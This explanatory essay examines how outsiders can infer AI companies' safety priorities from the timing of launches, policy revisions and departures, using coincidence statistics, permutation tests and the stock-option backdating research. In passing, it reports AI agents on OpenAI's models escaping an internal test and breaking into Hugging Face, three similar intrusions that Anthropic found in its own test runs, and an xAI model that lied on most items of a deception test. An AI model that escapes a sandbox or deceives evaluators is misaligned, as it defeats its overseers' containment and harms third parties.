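# Inferring AI companies' safety priorities from the timing of launches, policy changes and departures

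## What outsiders can see and what they want to infer

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic until Friday to lift its limits on military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract. The same day, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework, which sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

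The Indian broadcaster NDTV linked the two events in its headline, *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. KRDO, an American station that carried CNN's report, cited a source familiar with the matter who said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. Outsiders seldom see the minutes, drafts and emails that would settle such a disagreement, so they rely on the timing of public events. The question is when that timing is good evidence of an AI company's priorities.

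### The events, their readers and the trackers

Outsiders rely mostly on changes to usage policies and safety frameworks, launches and their safety reports, and departures or reorganisations of safety staff.

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its AI models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, among other things, designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. The company also reserves the right to agree on different limits with "certain governmental customers" where it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. An outsider who watches only the public policy could therefore miss an important change.

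Safety frameworks concern a company's own conduct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for risky behaviour, lists twelve companies that have one. Nine of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve allow for revisions. A revision is therefore ordinary in itself, and a reader has to look at what the company changed.

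Companies usually publish a safety report with each launch, also called a system card or model card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models, requires a transparency report of this kind each time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Readers then compare the report with the company's framework. When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a watchdog argued that the company had skipped safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this reading wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

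Departures are harder to interpret, because people leave for private reasons as well as public ones. Some people do explain why they left. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how a former employee spent months asking senior people in the field to act, and nearly all of them declined.

Journalists are the most visible interpreters of these events, and they sometimes start from only part of a document. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reported on one line of a long usage policy after Jane Manchun Wong posted a screenshot of it on X. Law enforcers also examine company conduct. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a multistate letter the following month, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment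 was isolated. Investors want to know about liabilities and delays. Rival companies watch one another's launches and sometimes cite them as reasons for their own decisions.

Several groups keep records for all these readers. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that began in early 2024, writes for "regulators, investors, and the wider public", and its Watchtower dashboard logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the group's own publication, Gallagher sorts recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. In one of the clearest cases, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the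 threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project also campaigns, so its classifications are arguments, but anyone can check the dates and wording against the original documents.

Other trackers are automated. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* checked 141 documents from 48 AI services twice a day, but its record stops on 1 December 2025. ConductAtlas covers 59 AI platforms and sorts changes by severity. Its entry *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) logs a change on 6 March 2026 that consisted of a deleted subtitle. Another entry, *Change record* (2026), dated 27 February, lists an "acceptable use change" that was actually the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which did not alter the policy's wording. A count of entries would include both, so each entry needs checking before the count is used to measure how often Anthropic rewrites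 its rules.

Primary texts are safer where they exist. Anthropic keeps superseded policies online, such as its *Usage Policy* (2024), so outsiders can compare the wording. But tracking texts won't reveal a change that a company makes only in the model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) questioned models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues over time and recorded which questions the models refused, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. The pattern of refusals gave evidence of policy changes, including some the companies had not announced.

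### What "priorities" means

A company shows how it ranks safety and speed by what it gives up when the two conflict. It gives up speed if it holds back a finished model for two months to complete a test, and some safety if it launches on schedule and completes the test afterwards. When the two don't conflict, an event is not evidence of how the company ranks them, even if it happens close in time to another event.

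A company's stated beliefs are weaker evidence of its intent than costly signals, which are actions that would require too great a sacrifice from a company without that intent. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might partly want to prevent a catastrophe and might also benefit from hindering its competitors. The request could also help OpenAI appear responsible to regulators and investors after the Hugging Face break-in. A public call for regulation requires so little sacrifice that any of these motives could explain it.

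Outsiders also mistake a company's level of competence for its priorities. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions that it had not noticed. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), they came from test environments that nobody had sealed "due to a misunderstanding". A decision to put speed first can lead to such a misunderstanding, since hurried staff misunderstand more, but an outsider who sees only the lapse cannot tell whether it did.

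Companies also do some things because a government requires them to or gives them strong reason to. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, apparently out of concern about its cyber capabilities. Someone who knew only that access stayed narrow might credit the company with caution when it had not been free to widen access, or might suspect a commercial motive that played no part.

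Even with all this set aside, a company may have no single intent. Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic on why the company gave up its binding commitments in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, an outsider, METR's policy director Chris Painter, interpreted the change as a move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. These accounts are compatible. People in one company can support the same policy for different reasons, and some may have opposed it.

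Google is a clearer example. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, co-signed a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google itself signed a deal with the Pentagon that, according to Transformer, blindsided and enraged some employees. Each of these facts suggests a different answer to what "Google" wanted.

It is therefore more useful to treat a priority as a pattern in a company's decisions and leave open whose motive lay behind any one of them. The pattern may differ between areas. In the week Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept two limits on the use of its models, against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, President Trump announced on 27 February that the government was ending its contract with the company because of those limits. The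 $200 million cited in Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026) was therefore a real cost, although Fortune (2026) judged that Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract and that the wider threat to its business was the greater danger. Anthropic's decisions to give up a safety commitment for competitiveness and to forgo revenue for safety were at most four days apart.

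### Three dates for every event

A reader has to know when two events happened before asking whether they fall close together. Most events have three dates: the decision date, when the company settled on the change; the public date, when outsiders could learn of it; and the effective date, when it came into force.

Anthropic's latest change to its usage policy shows how the choice of date can affect what outsiders infer. The company announced the change on 8 October 2026 and made it effective on 12 November. Americans voted on 3 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording and found that the new policy no longer included a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Going by the announcement date, Anthropic loosened its election rules 26 days before the vote, which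 looks like a favour to campaigns. Going by the effective date, it kept the ban until nine days after the vote, which looks like a precaution against misuse by campaigns.

The effective date is the right one for establishing what campaigns were allowed to do, but inferring what the company was thinking requires the decision date, which Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) does not give. The company presents the change as its yearly revision and says it draws on misuse observed over the past year, some of which it had described in a September report. Drafting therefore ended fairly late, but the company could have decided on campaign targeting at any point before then.

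Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on 15 August that took effect on 15 September, a gap of 31 days compared with 35 in 2026. A notice period of about a month is therefore routine, and an election falling within it needs no special explanation. The notice period does not explain why the announcement came in October. Under the previous year's calendar, though, campaigns would have had the looser rule for seven weeks before the vote. If the timing suggests anything, it is that Anthropic was not doing them a favour.

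Recorded dates can also mislead. ConductAtlas listed this change under 9 October, the day after the announcement, but its stored copy dates from 21 October and has 12 November printed on it. Anthropic posted the new text of its *Usage Policy* (2026) on its website weeks before it applied, so a copy saved in October doesn't prove which rule was in force on polling day. Reports can also disagree about the public date. KRDO put February's framework change on Tuesday and NDTV put it on Wednesday, which matters to any argument that the change came on the same day as the ultimatum.

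### Four explanations for two events close together

When two events fall close together, the obvious explanation is that the first caused the second. Sometimes the participants confirm this. For example, the Hugging Face break-in prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own three intrusions.

When people act on what they expect, their response can also appear on a timeline before its cause. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate and thinner document written to satisfy SB 53, just before the law took effect. A reader who looks for causes only among earlier events will miss this explanation.

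A common cause is a third factor that produces both events. METR records that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that four more joined later. When two of them published within weeks of each other, their shared promise could explain the timing without either having copied the other. Government review may come to affect launches in a similar way. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models, so a slow review could delay several releases at once.

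The two events may also be unrelated. When events are frequent, it is easy to underestimate how often they fall close together by chance. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's safety framework between February and May 2026 alone, so almost anything that happened to the company that spring happened close to a framework revision.

The February sequence has the same possible explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum is unlikely to have caused a framework published the same day, because a company does not ordinarily rewrite such a plan in hours. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic acted in anticipation of the ultimatum, since the Center for AI Safety describes several weeks of tension beforehand. But the Pentagon wanted freedom in how it used the models, and the framework governs how Anthropic develops and tests them, so dropping the pause commitment would have been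 a concession on a point the Pentagon had not raised. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the demand outright. Competitive pressure, which Kaplan gave as a reason, is enough to explain the framework change without pressure from the Pentagon.

### How far one event should move a reader

Ruling explanations in or out is rarely possible from dates alone. What a reader can do is ask how much more probable an event is under one explanation than under another. That figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, in its odds form, shows what to do with it:

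posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company puts speed first, and the company then loosens a rule shortly before a launch. If companies that put speed first do this 40% of the time and other companies do it 20% of the time, the event doubles the odds from 30 to 70 to 60 to 70, a probability of 46%. If other companies do it a third of the time, the odds rise only to 36 to 70, a probability of 34%. The event fits the suspicion equally well in both cases, but it is weaker evidence in the second because other companies do the same thing more often. People who accuse a company based on timing usually leave out how often other companies do it.

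| Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 30% | Reader who starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 34% | 64% |
| 2 | 46% | 75% |
| 5 | 68% | 88% |
| 21 | 90% | 97% |

For a single event to raise a reader's estimate that a company puts speed first from 30% to 90%, the event must be 21 times as likely at such a company as at one that doesn't. Few policy edits can be such strong evidence. The two columns also show why a watchdog and an investor can agree on the weight of an event and still disagree about the company.

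Several pieces of weak evidence can add up if they are independent. Two events with a ratio of 2 each raise the first reader's estimate from 30% to 63%. But if a single legal deadline produced both events, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice.

An event's content and its date also need separate likelihood ratios. Anthropic's decision to give up a promise to pause is evidence about its priorities whatever the date. The timing of that decision, on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, is a second observation. Its ratio depends on how probable it was that a framework revision and a quarrel with the Pentagon would fall in the same week if they were unrelated.

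## How often events coincide by chance

A policy change a few days from a launch means little if the company launches a model every fortnight, but it is worth investigating if the company launches only twice a year.

### The coincidence formula

Suppose a company launches λ models a year and changes a policy on a date that has nothing to do with any of them. An observer sets a coincidence window of w days around the policy change. Three days either side, plus the day itself, makes w = 7. An average day has λ/365 launches, so the window contains λw/365 of them on average. If launches are independent of one another and equally likely on every day of the year, the number in the window follows the Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding none is exp(−λw/365). The probability of at least one is therefore:

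P = 1 − exp(−λw/365)

With 30 launches a year and a window of seven days either side of an event (15 days), P, the probability that at least one launch falls in the window by chance, is 1 − exp(−1.23), or 71%. With 12 launches a year and three days either side (7 days), it is 1 − exp(−0.23), or 21%.

This probability, P, also limits how strong the evidence from timing can be. Even if companies that put speed first always changed their policies near a launch, and other companies did so only by chance, the likelihood ratio of a match would be 1/P.

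| Launches a year | Window | Chance of a match | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 days either side | 21% | 4.9 |
| 12 | 7 days either side | 39% | 2.6 |
| 30 | 3 days either side | 44% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 7 days either side | 71% | 1.4 |

A reader who starts at 30% can get to 68% in the first row, but only to 38% in the last.

The formula gives too high a figure when launches cluster. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which records releases to software developers, lists six models for 6 October 2025, the day of the company's developer conference. Six launches on one day cover no more of the calendar than one launch. If a company made its 30 launches on only ten separate dates, the 71% would fall to 34%. An observer should therefore count launch dates rather than models.

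Weekends affect the estimate only when the window is very short. Companies mostly launch on working days, so a policy change made on a working day has about a 4.5% chance of sharing its date with one of 12 launches, rather than the 3.2% the formula gives. A seven-day window always contains five working days, so it needs no correction.

### Few events, little power

An outsider who studies one company seldom has more than a handful of policy changes to work with. Suppose there are six in a year and each has a 21% chance of falling near a launch. Chance alone would then produce about one match on average, three or more about 11% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the outsider would need at least four matches out of six.

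This makes real patterns easy to miss. If the company did time its policy changes, so that each had a 50% chance of falling near a launch, four or more matches would still turn up in only 34% of years. In the other years, the observer would find nothing significant and might wrongly clear the company. With 20 policy changes, the observer would need at least eight matches and would find them 87% of the time.

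But 20 changes take years to accumulate. METR dates the first safety framework to September 2023. Anthropic's first version is from that month, and Anthropic (2026) lists seven versions up to the end of April 2026. A company can change its leadership, finances and priorities several times before an outsider has a usable sample.

### The permutation test

An observer who has the actual dates can do without the assumption that launches are spread at random. In a permutation test, the observer breaks any link between the two lists of dates and sees how many matches remain:

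1. Choose a window and count the policy changes that fall within it of a launch.
2. Leave the launch dates alone and move the policy changes. They can be shuffled, so that each gets a new random date within the period, or shifted, so that the whole list moves by the same number of days and dates that run off the end re-enter at the beginning.
3. Count the matches again.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or so with shuffled dates, or once for every possible shift.
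5. Find the share of these runs that have at least as many matches as the real dates. If the share is small, chance is a poor explanation.

Shifting is safer than shuffling when policy changes cluster. Suppose a company edits three policies in one week, and that week happens to include a launch. Shuffling scatters the edits across the year and treats them as independent. If each has a 21% chance of coinciding with a launch, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. Shifting keeps the edits together, so they mostly coincide with launches or miss them as a group, and the probability that all three coincide is close to 21%. Shuffling would therefore make an ordinary busy week look like strong evidence.

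Climate researchers have developed a more general version of this method, which Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015) used in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* to test whether floods set off epidemics. They took 3,468 floods and 1,152 outbreaks from 1950 to 2009, counted the coincidences within each country, and added them up. To estimate what chance would produce, they redrew the dates of each country's floods and outbreaks at random 1,000 times. In the real data, about 20% of outbreaks followed a flood within a month, and about 7% of floods were followed by an outbreak within a month. Both shares were higher than in 99% of the random draws.

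Adding up coincidences country by country helps overcome small samples. An observer could likewise compare each AI company's policy changes with its own launches and then pool the counts. The same overlap was 20% of outbreaks but 7% of floods, because there were three times as many floods. A critic can similarly choose to report the share of policy changes that came near a launch or the share of launches that came near a policy change.

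*CoinCalc* (2016), which describes software for running the method, notes that it uses only the timing of events. This limits the method because a corrected typo counts as much as an abandoned promise.

### A test on Anthropic's dates

Anthropic publishes enough dates for a small test. Its *Release notes* (2026) list new models on 12 dates between 1 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, all weekdays. In the same year, the company introduced new versions of its safety framework on 24 February, 2 April and 29 April. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July, and the company announced its new usage policy on 8 October. These five policy changes can be shifted together through the year, each by the same number of days, which gives 365 possible positions, including the real one.

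| Window | Days of the year near a launch | Policy changes near a launch | Shifts with at least as many matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days either side | 83 (23%) | 1 of 5 | 282 (77%) |
| 7 days either side | 159 (44%) | 2 of 5 | 259 (71%) |
| 14 days either side | 250 (68%) | 5 of 5 | 41 (11%) |

The first two rows roughly match what chance predicts. In the third, all five changes came within a fortnight of a new model, but this could also be chance. Two-thirds of the year lay within a fortnight of a new model, and 41 of the 365 shifts also put all five changes that close to one.

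The table omits version 3.3 of the framework, which came out in May. Including it would leave the 11% figure at 8% or higher, whatever its exact date.

The order of events weakens the pattern further. If a company loosened its rules to clear the way for a launch, as critics usually suspect, the policy change should come first. Only once did a policy change precede a launch by a fortnight or less, when version 3.1 of the framework came out 14 days before the model Claude Opus 4.7. That revision does not look like a loosening of the rules, because Anthropic described the edits as clarifications, and one of them confirmed that the company remained free to pause development even where the framework did not require it.

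The closest match, on 8 October, was also the least surprising. Anthropic launched models on 1, 22 and 28 September and 7 October, so a usage policy announced on any of the 30 days from 15 September to 14 October would have fallen within a week of a launch and counted as a match.

Five events are too few to detect anything but a very strong tendency, so they don't prove that Anthropic ignores its launch schedule when it changes its policies.

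### Choices made after seeing the dates

Someone who wanted to accuse Anthropic could report only the third row of the table. Observers can choose the window, among other things, after seeing the dates, often without noticing that they are choosing.

The number of matches also depends on what counts as a launch. With a window of seven days either side, two of the five policy changes match a launch. On 1 July Anthropic restored access to two models it had suspended in June. If that counts as a launch, the framework of 8 July is a third match. If every product announcement in the release notes counts, there are four matches.

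The effect of such freedom is easy to calculate. Suppose an observer compares one policy change with five types of event: model launches, government contracts, funding rounds, staff departures and court hearings. If each type has a 21% chance of a match and the types are independent, the chance that at least one matches is:

1 − 0.79⁵ = 69%

An observer who then reports only the match makes a likely result look unlikely. The highest possible likelihood ratio falls from 4.9 to 1.4. If the observer also checks four companies, there are 20 comparisons and a 99% chance of at least one match.

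The choice of company also affects how many matches appear. OpenAI added or updated models on about 27 days in the year to October 2026, and at that rate the formula gives any date roughly a two-in-three chance of a match within seven days. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a changelog with four entries since October 2023, three of which fall within seven days of a new model in the company's list of releases to developers. These matches make OpenAI look more suspicious than Anthropic, even though frequent releases make matches likely by chance. The rate was lower in earlier years, so the older matches are somewhat more surprising, but one of the three was with gpt-oss-safeguard, a specialised model for safety classification that few people would call a major launch.

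Observers can even choose which list of launches to use. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on 18 December 2025. In the developer list, GPT-5.2 launched seven days earlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, have no entry for that launch, so an observer who relied on them would find no match.

Trivial entries in automated trackers can also produce matches. ConductAtlas (2026) logged changes to OpenAI's usage policy on 23 May, 25 June and 29 June 2026. OpenAI's own changelog has no entries between October 2025 and October 2026, and the changes on 23 May and 29 June affected only the language menu. Yet all three dates fall within a week of a model update, so an observer who treated every tracker entry as a real policy change would find three matches out of three.

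The simplest protection is to choose the window, the type of event and the companies before looking at the dates, or to form a suspicion on old dates and test it on new ones. If it is too late for that, the observer can repeat the whole search inside the permutation test. For every shift of the dates, they try each window and type of event, keep the most striking result, and compare it with the most striking result from the real dates. The comparison is fair because the observer has the same freedom of choice with the shifted dates as with the real ones.

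Donges and colleagues had a similar problem because they tried windows from zero to 24 months. They argued that the standard corrections for multiple tests did not suit their case, so they simulated unrelated floods and outbreaks and checked how often four windows would pass the 99% test by chance. This happened in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations.

### Shared calendars

A permutation test can show that two lists of dates overlap more than chance would explain, but it can't identify the cause, which may be that both follow the same calendar.

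In the flood study, floods and outbreaks coincided more often than expected within three months, then no more often than expected, and then more often again at nine to 13 months. Some of the later effect may be real, since a flood can leave people poorer and more vulnerable to disease. But Donges and colleagues warned that in tropical countries both floods and epidemics cluster in the rainy season. A flood in one rainy season will therefore tend to precede an outbreak in the next by about a year, even if the two are unrelated.

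Laws also cause companies' policy changes to cluster at certain times. OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 January 2025, four days before the first bans in the European Union's AI Act began to apply. According to the changelog, the update was meant to clarify prohibitions "under applicable laws". OpenAI's current policy contains several restrictions that resemble those bans, including ones on social scoring and on inferring people's emotions at work. The legal deadline is a more plausible reason for the date than the launch of the model o3-mini on 31 January, which probably fell in the same week by chance. An observer who suspected that OpenAI timed policy changes around launches would still count the two events as a match.

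Annual conferences concentrate launches in the same way. OpenAI released batches of new features at its developer conferences on 1 October 2024 and 6 October 2025. If a company also reviews its policies every autumn, the launches and the review will fall close together each year without anyone planning it. Funding rounds can have the same effect, because a company about to meet investors has reason both to show them a new model and to have its lawyers tidy up its policies.

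Comparing real dates with random ones is misleading in all these cases, because nobody would have chosen the dates at random. Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues made this objection in *Misconceptions about Backdating and Probability* to research on stock option grants, where investigators had thousands of events to study. A company might grant options when it thought its shares were undervalued, or when staff met a production deadline, and either habit would produce a pattern that looked too favorable to be chance.

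With enough years of data, an observer can account for seasonal patterns by shifting the policy dates by whole years, so that an October change stays in October but is compared with another year's launches. AI companies' records are mostly too short for this. It is more practical to check competitors that were subject to the same law but launched nothing that month. If they changed the same rule in the same week, the legal deadline explains the timing better than the launch does.

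## Stock option grants: how dates exposed backdating

Comolli and colleagues pointed out that companies do not choose dates at random, so a suspicious pattern in the dates of stock option grants may have an innocent cause. Other researchers got around this problem and used public dates and share prices to show that many American companies had picked grant dates in hindsight. Investigators later found evidence of this inside the companies.

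A stock option gives its owner the right to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Most companies set it equal to the share price on the day of the grant, which makes the option "at the money". If a share costs $50 on that day and $70 when an executive uses the option, the executive gains $20 a share. If the company had granted the option on a day when the share cost $40, the gain would have been $30. In research that Buell (1999) described for Stanford's business school, each dollar off the exercise price added about 68 cents to the value of an option, or $44,200 for an average grant of 65,000 options.

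Backdating means recording an earlier day, when the share price was lower, as an option's grant date. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explained in *Testimony Concerning Options Backdating* (2006) that a company would have lost two advantages by openly setting a lower exercise price. Accounting rules let companies leave at-the-money options, whose exercise price equals the market price on the grant date, out of their expenses, but not options priced below the market. Tax law also let companies deduct at-the-money options when an executive's pay exceeded $1 million, which they could not do with salary. Backdating gave the executive the lower price and let the company keep both advantages.

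When a company backdated a grant, it made its decision after the option's official effective date, reversing the usual order. Outsiders learned of the grant even later, often by several months.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

*Good Timing* (Yermack, 1996) studied 620 stock option grants to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after a grant, the company's shares had an average abnormal return, meaning the part of the return not explained by the wider market, of more than 2%. Favourable quarterly results also tended to follow soon after the grants. Yermack concluded that executives knew what their companies were about to announce and had arranged to receive options just before good news, a practice later called spring-loading.

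Yermack considered and rejected several other explanations, including the possibility that companies had timed the news around the grants rather than the grants around the news. An earlier draft, Yermack (1995), had found the same pattern in 591 grants and noted that they stayed secret for many months. Investors therefore could not have been reacting to the grants. The secrecy also gave companies months to choose a convenient grant date retroactively, but Yermack did not draw that conclusion.

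David Aboody and Ron Kasznik thought companies timed their news around option grants. They examined 2,039 grants at 572 companies that awarded options at about the same time every year, reasoning that an executive could not time a grant whose date was already fixed. Share prices still rose abnormally after these grants, by almost 2% in 30 days. According to Buell, companies were also more likely to release bad news before the grant and hold back good news until after it.

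Aboody and Kasznik's definition of a scheduled grant was too loose. It included any grant made within a week of the previous year's date, which left a company about two weeks to choose from. When Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, counted only grants made within one day of the anniversary, he could no longer discern the price pattern. This suggests that many of the "scheduled" grants did not have fixed dates, though it does not refute the evidence that companies timed their announcements.

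*On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (Lie, 2005) covered 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002. For grants that followed no yearly schedule, share prices fell by an abnormal 3% in the 30 trading days before the grant, then rose by 2% in the next ten days and by almost 2% more in the 20 days after that. This pattern grew stronger over the years. Executives would have needed remarkable skill to achieve it by foresight.

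To test whether foresight was a plausible explanation, Lie examined the part of each share's return that market-wide movements explained. An executive may know that the company will announce poor results next week, but has no inside knowledge of where the whole stock market is going. Lie compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, each between one and six months away. The market-wide part of the return was unusually low before the real grants and unusually high after them. Someone who picks the date afterwards can easily produce this result, because a price chart shows the low prices whatever caused them.

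If companies habitually granted options after the market fell, that would not explain why the market rose afterwards. It was harder to rule out that executives could forecast the market. Lie acknowledged evidence that insiders could do this over long periods, and Heron, Lie and Perry (2007) recount in *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants* that other researchers argued they could also do it over short ones. Lie's results also could not show how much of the pattern came from backdating. But Lie mentioned in a footnote a new reporting rule that was likely to affect the timing of grants, and this rule made a better test possible.

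### The two-day reporting rule

Under the old rules, as the SEC later described them, insiders had to report transactions within ten days after the end of the month in which they took place. Executives could often report option grants later, up to 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. A grant made in January might therefore stay secret for more than a year. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. From 29 August 2002, the act required insiders to report transactions within two business days.

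If companies were choosing dates in hindsight, the price pattern should have shrunk, because they now had only two days to look back over. If executives were instead receiving options before good news, or companies were changing when they released news, the pattern should have continued, because faster reporting would not have prevented either practice.

In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) compared 1,647 unscheduled grants from the last 32 months of the old rules with 1,578 from the first 27 months of the new ones, all at large companies. The average abnormal fall in the stock price in the week before a grant was roughly six times as large under the old rules as under the new ones, and the rise in the week after was roughly five times as large.

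The next sample covered 3,735 grants at companies of all sizes under the new rule, sorted by how quickly executives had reported them. About half of the reports came on the second day, and about a fifth came after the deadline.

| Reported after the grant | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 trading days before | Abnormal return, 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
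| 2 trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| 3 trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than 3 trading days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Neither figure in the first row differs significantly from zero, so the pattern vanished when executives reported within a day. It was strongest and lasted longest when they reported late. For grants reported on the second day, prices fell by 0.42% on the grant date and rose by 0.69% the next day, and most of the abnormal movement occurred within the short period from which a company could still pick a past date. For the latest reports, the movement lasted for weeks.

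The new rule arrived just as investors were watching executives more closely after Enron, and that scrutiny may have made executives more careful. Heron and Lie accepted that this could have contributed to the fall, but argued that it did not explain why the pattern differed so much between prompt and late reports in the same period, under the same scrutiny.

However, executives chose when to report, and those who did so within a day may have worked at more scrupulous companies, which would have avoided spring-loading as well. The absence of a pattern among them is therefore weaker evidence about what other companies did. But backdating, unlike a difference in scruples, explains why the abnormal movement lasted about as long as the reporting delay.

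Some companies probably spring-loaded grants too. The finance researcher Rik Sen measured returns from the day a grant was reported, when the company could no longer backdate it. After reports of grants that followed no yearly schedule, shares had an average abnormal return of 1.79% over the next 50 trading days, compared with 0.56% for grants that investors could have expected. Sen took this as a sign of spring-loading. Heron and Lie had found little abnormal return after the report, but they concentrated on the first three days.

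### Estimating how many grants companies manipulated

A price pattern averaged over thousands of grants could come from a few extreme cases or from many modest ones. Heron and Lie (2009) wanted to know how common manipulation was, so in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* they looked at how often the pattern appeared rather than how large it was. For each grant, they took the stock's return over the 20 trading days after the grant and subtracted its return over the 20 trading days before. If a company grants options at a low point, the price falls before the grant and rises after it, so the difference is positive.

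Suppose that companies manipulated a fraction p of all grants and that every manipulated grant has a positive difference. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, consists of honest grants. If their dates have nothing to do with the share price, half of them should have a negative difference by chance. All the negative differences come from this half, so their share of the total, q, is:

q = 0.5 × (1 − p)

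Solving for p gives the estimator:

p = 1 − 2q

In the data, about 43% of the differences were negative, so p = 1 − 0.86, or 14%. Out of every 1,000 grants, the 430 with negative differences are all honest, and about as many honest grants should have positive differences. That accounts for 860 grants and leaves 140 that companies manipulated.

An estimated 13.6% of the 39,888 grants between 1996 and 2005 were backdated or otherwise manipulated. Companies had the most to gain from manipulating unscheduled at-the-money grants, because they could move the grant date and that date determined the exercise price.

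| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| All grants, 1996–2005 | 39,888 | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled, at the money, before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| Unscheduled, at the money, after the rule | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| – reported on time | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| – reported late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

The rule cut the frequency of manipulation by more than half. The price pattern shrank even more, because a company that could look back only two days gained less from each manipulated grant. Manipulation remained nearly as common among grants reported late as it had been before the rule. But the estimate implies that about four in five of these late-reported grants were not manipulated, so lateness alone was poor evidence against a particular company.

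Manipulation was also more common at companies with volatile share prices. Before the rule, the estimated rate was 29.0% at companies with the most volatile prices and 13.6% at those with the most stable ones. Choosing a month's lowest price in hindsight pays more when prices are volatile, because the lowest price is further below the others.

The estimator depends on the assumption that half of all honest grants have a negative difference. Heron and Lie checked this by replacing each grant date with a random date three to six months away. Only 48% of the differences were then positive. If the same were true of honest grants, 52% would have negative differences, and the estimate for all grants would rise from 13.6% to about 17%.

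The estimator also misses some backdated grants. If a share price has risen for two months, but more slowly in the second, a company that looks back one month will choose the earliest day available. The price rose faster before that day than after it, so the difference is negative and the grant does not appear backdated. Heron and Lie could reduce this error for grants reported on the second day, because they knew how far back a company could have looked. Using returns over two days instead of 20 raised the estimate for that group from 9.9% to 11.8%.

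Other practices could make the estimate too high. Spring-loading produces positive differences, and so does an innocent habit of granting options when shares look undervalued, a possibility Comolli and colleagues raised. But executives who reported promptly could have had the same habit, and the estimate for grants reported within a day was only 0.3%.

### Why these dates were good evidence

About 57% of the return differences were positive, only slightly more than the roughly half expected by chance. Luck alone would produce a share at least that high about 10% of the time in a sample of 100 grants, but it is not a plausible explanation in a sample of almost 40,000. By comparison, the test of Anthropic's dates in the previous section had only five policy changes.

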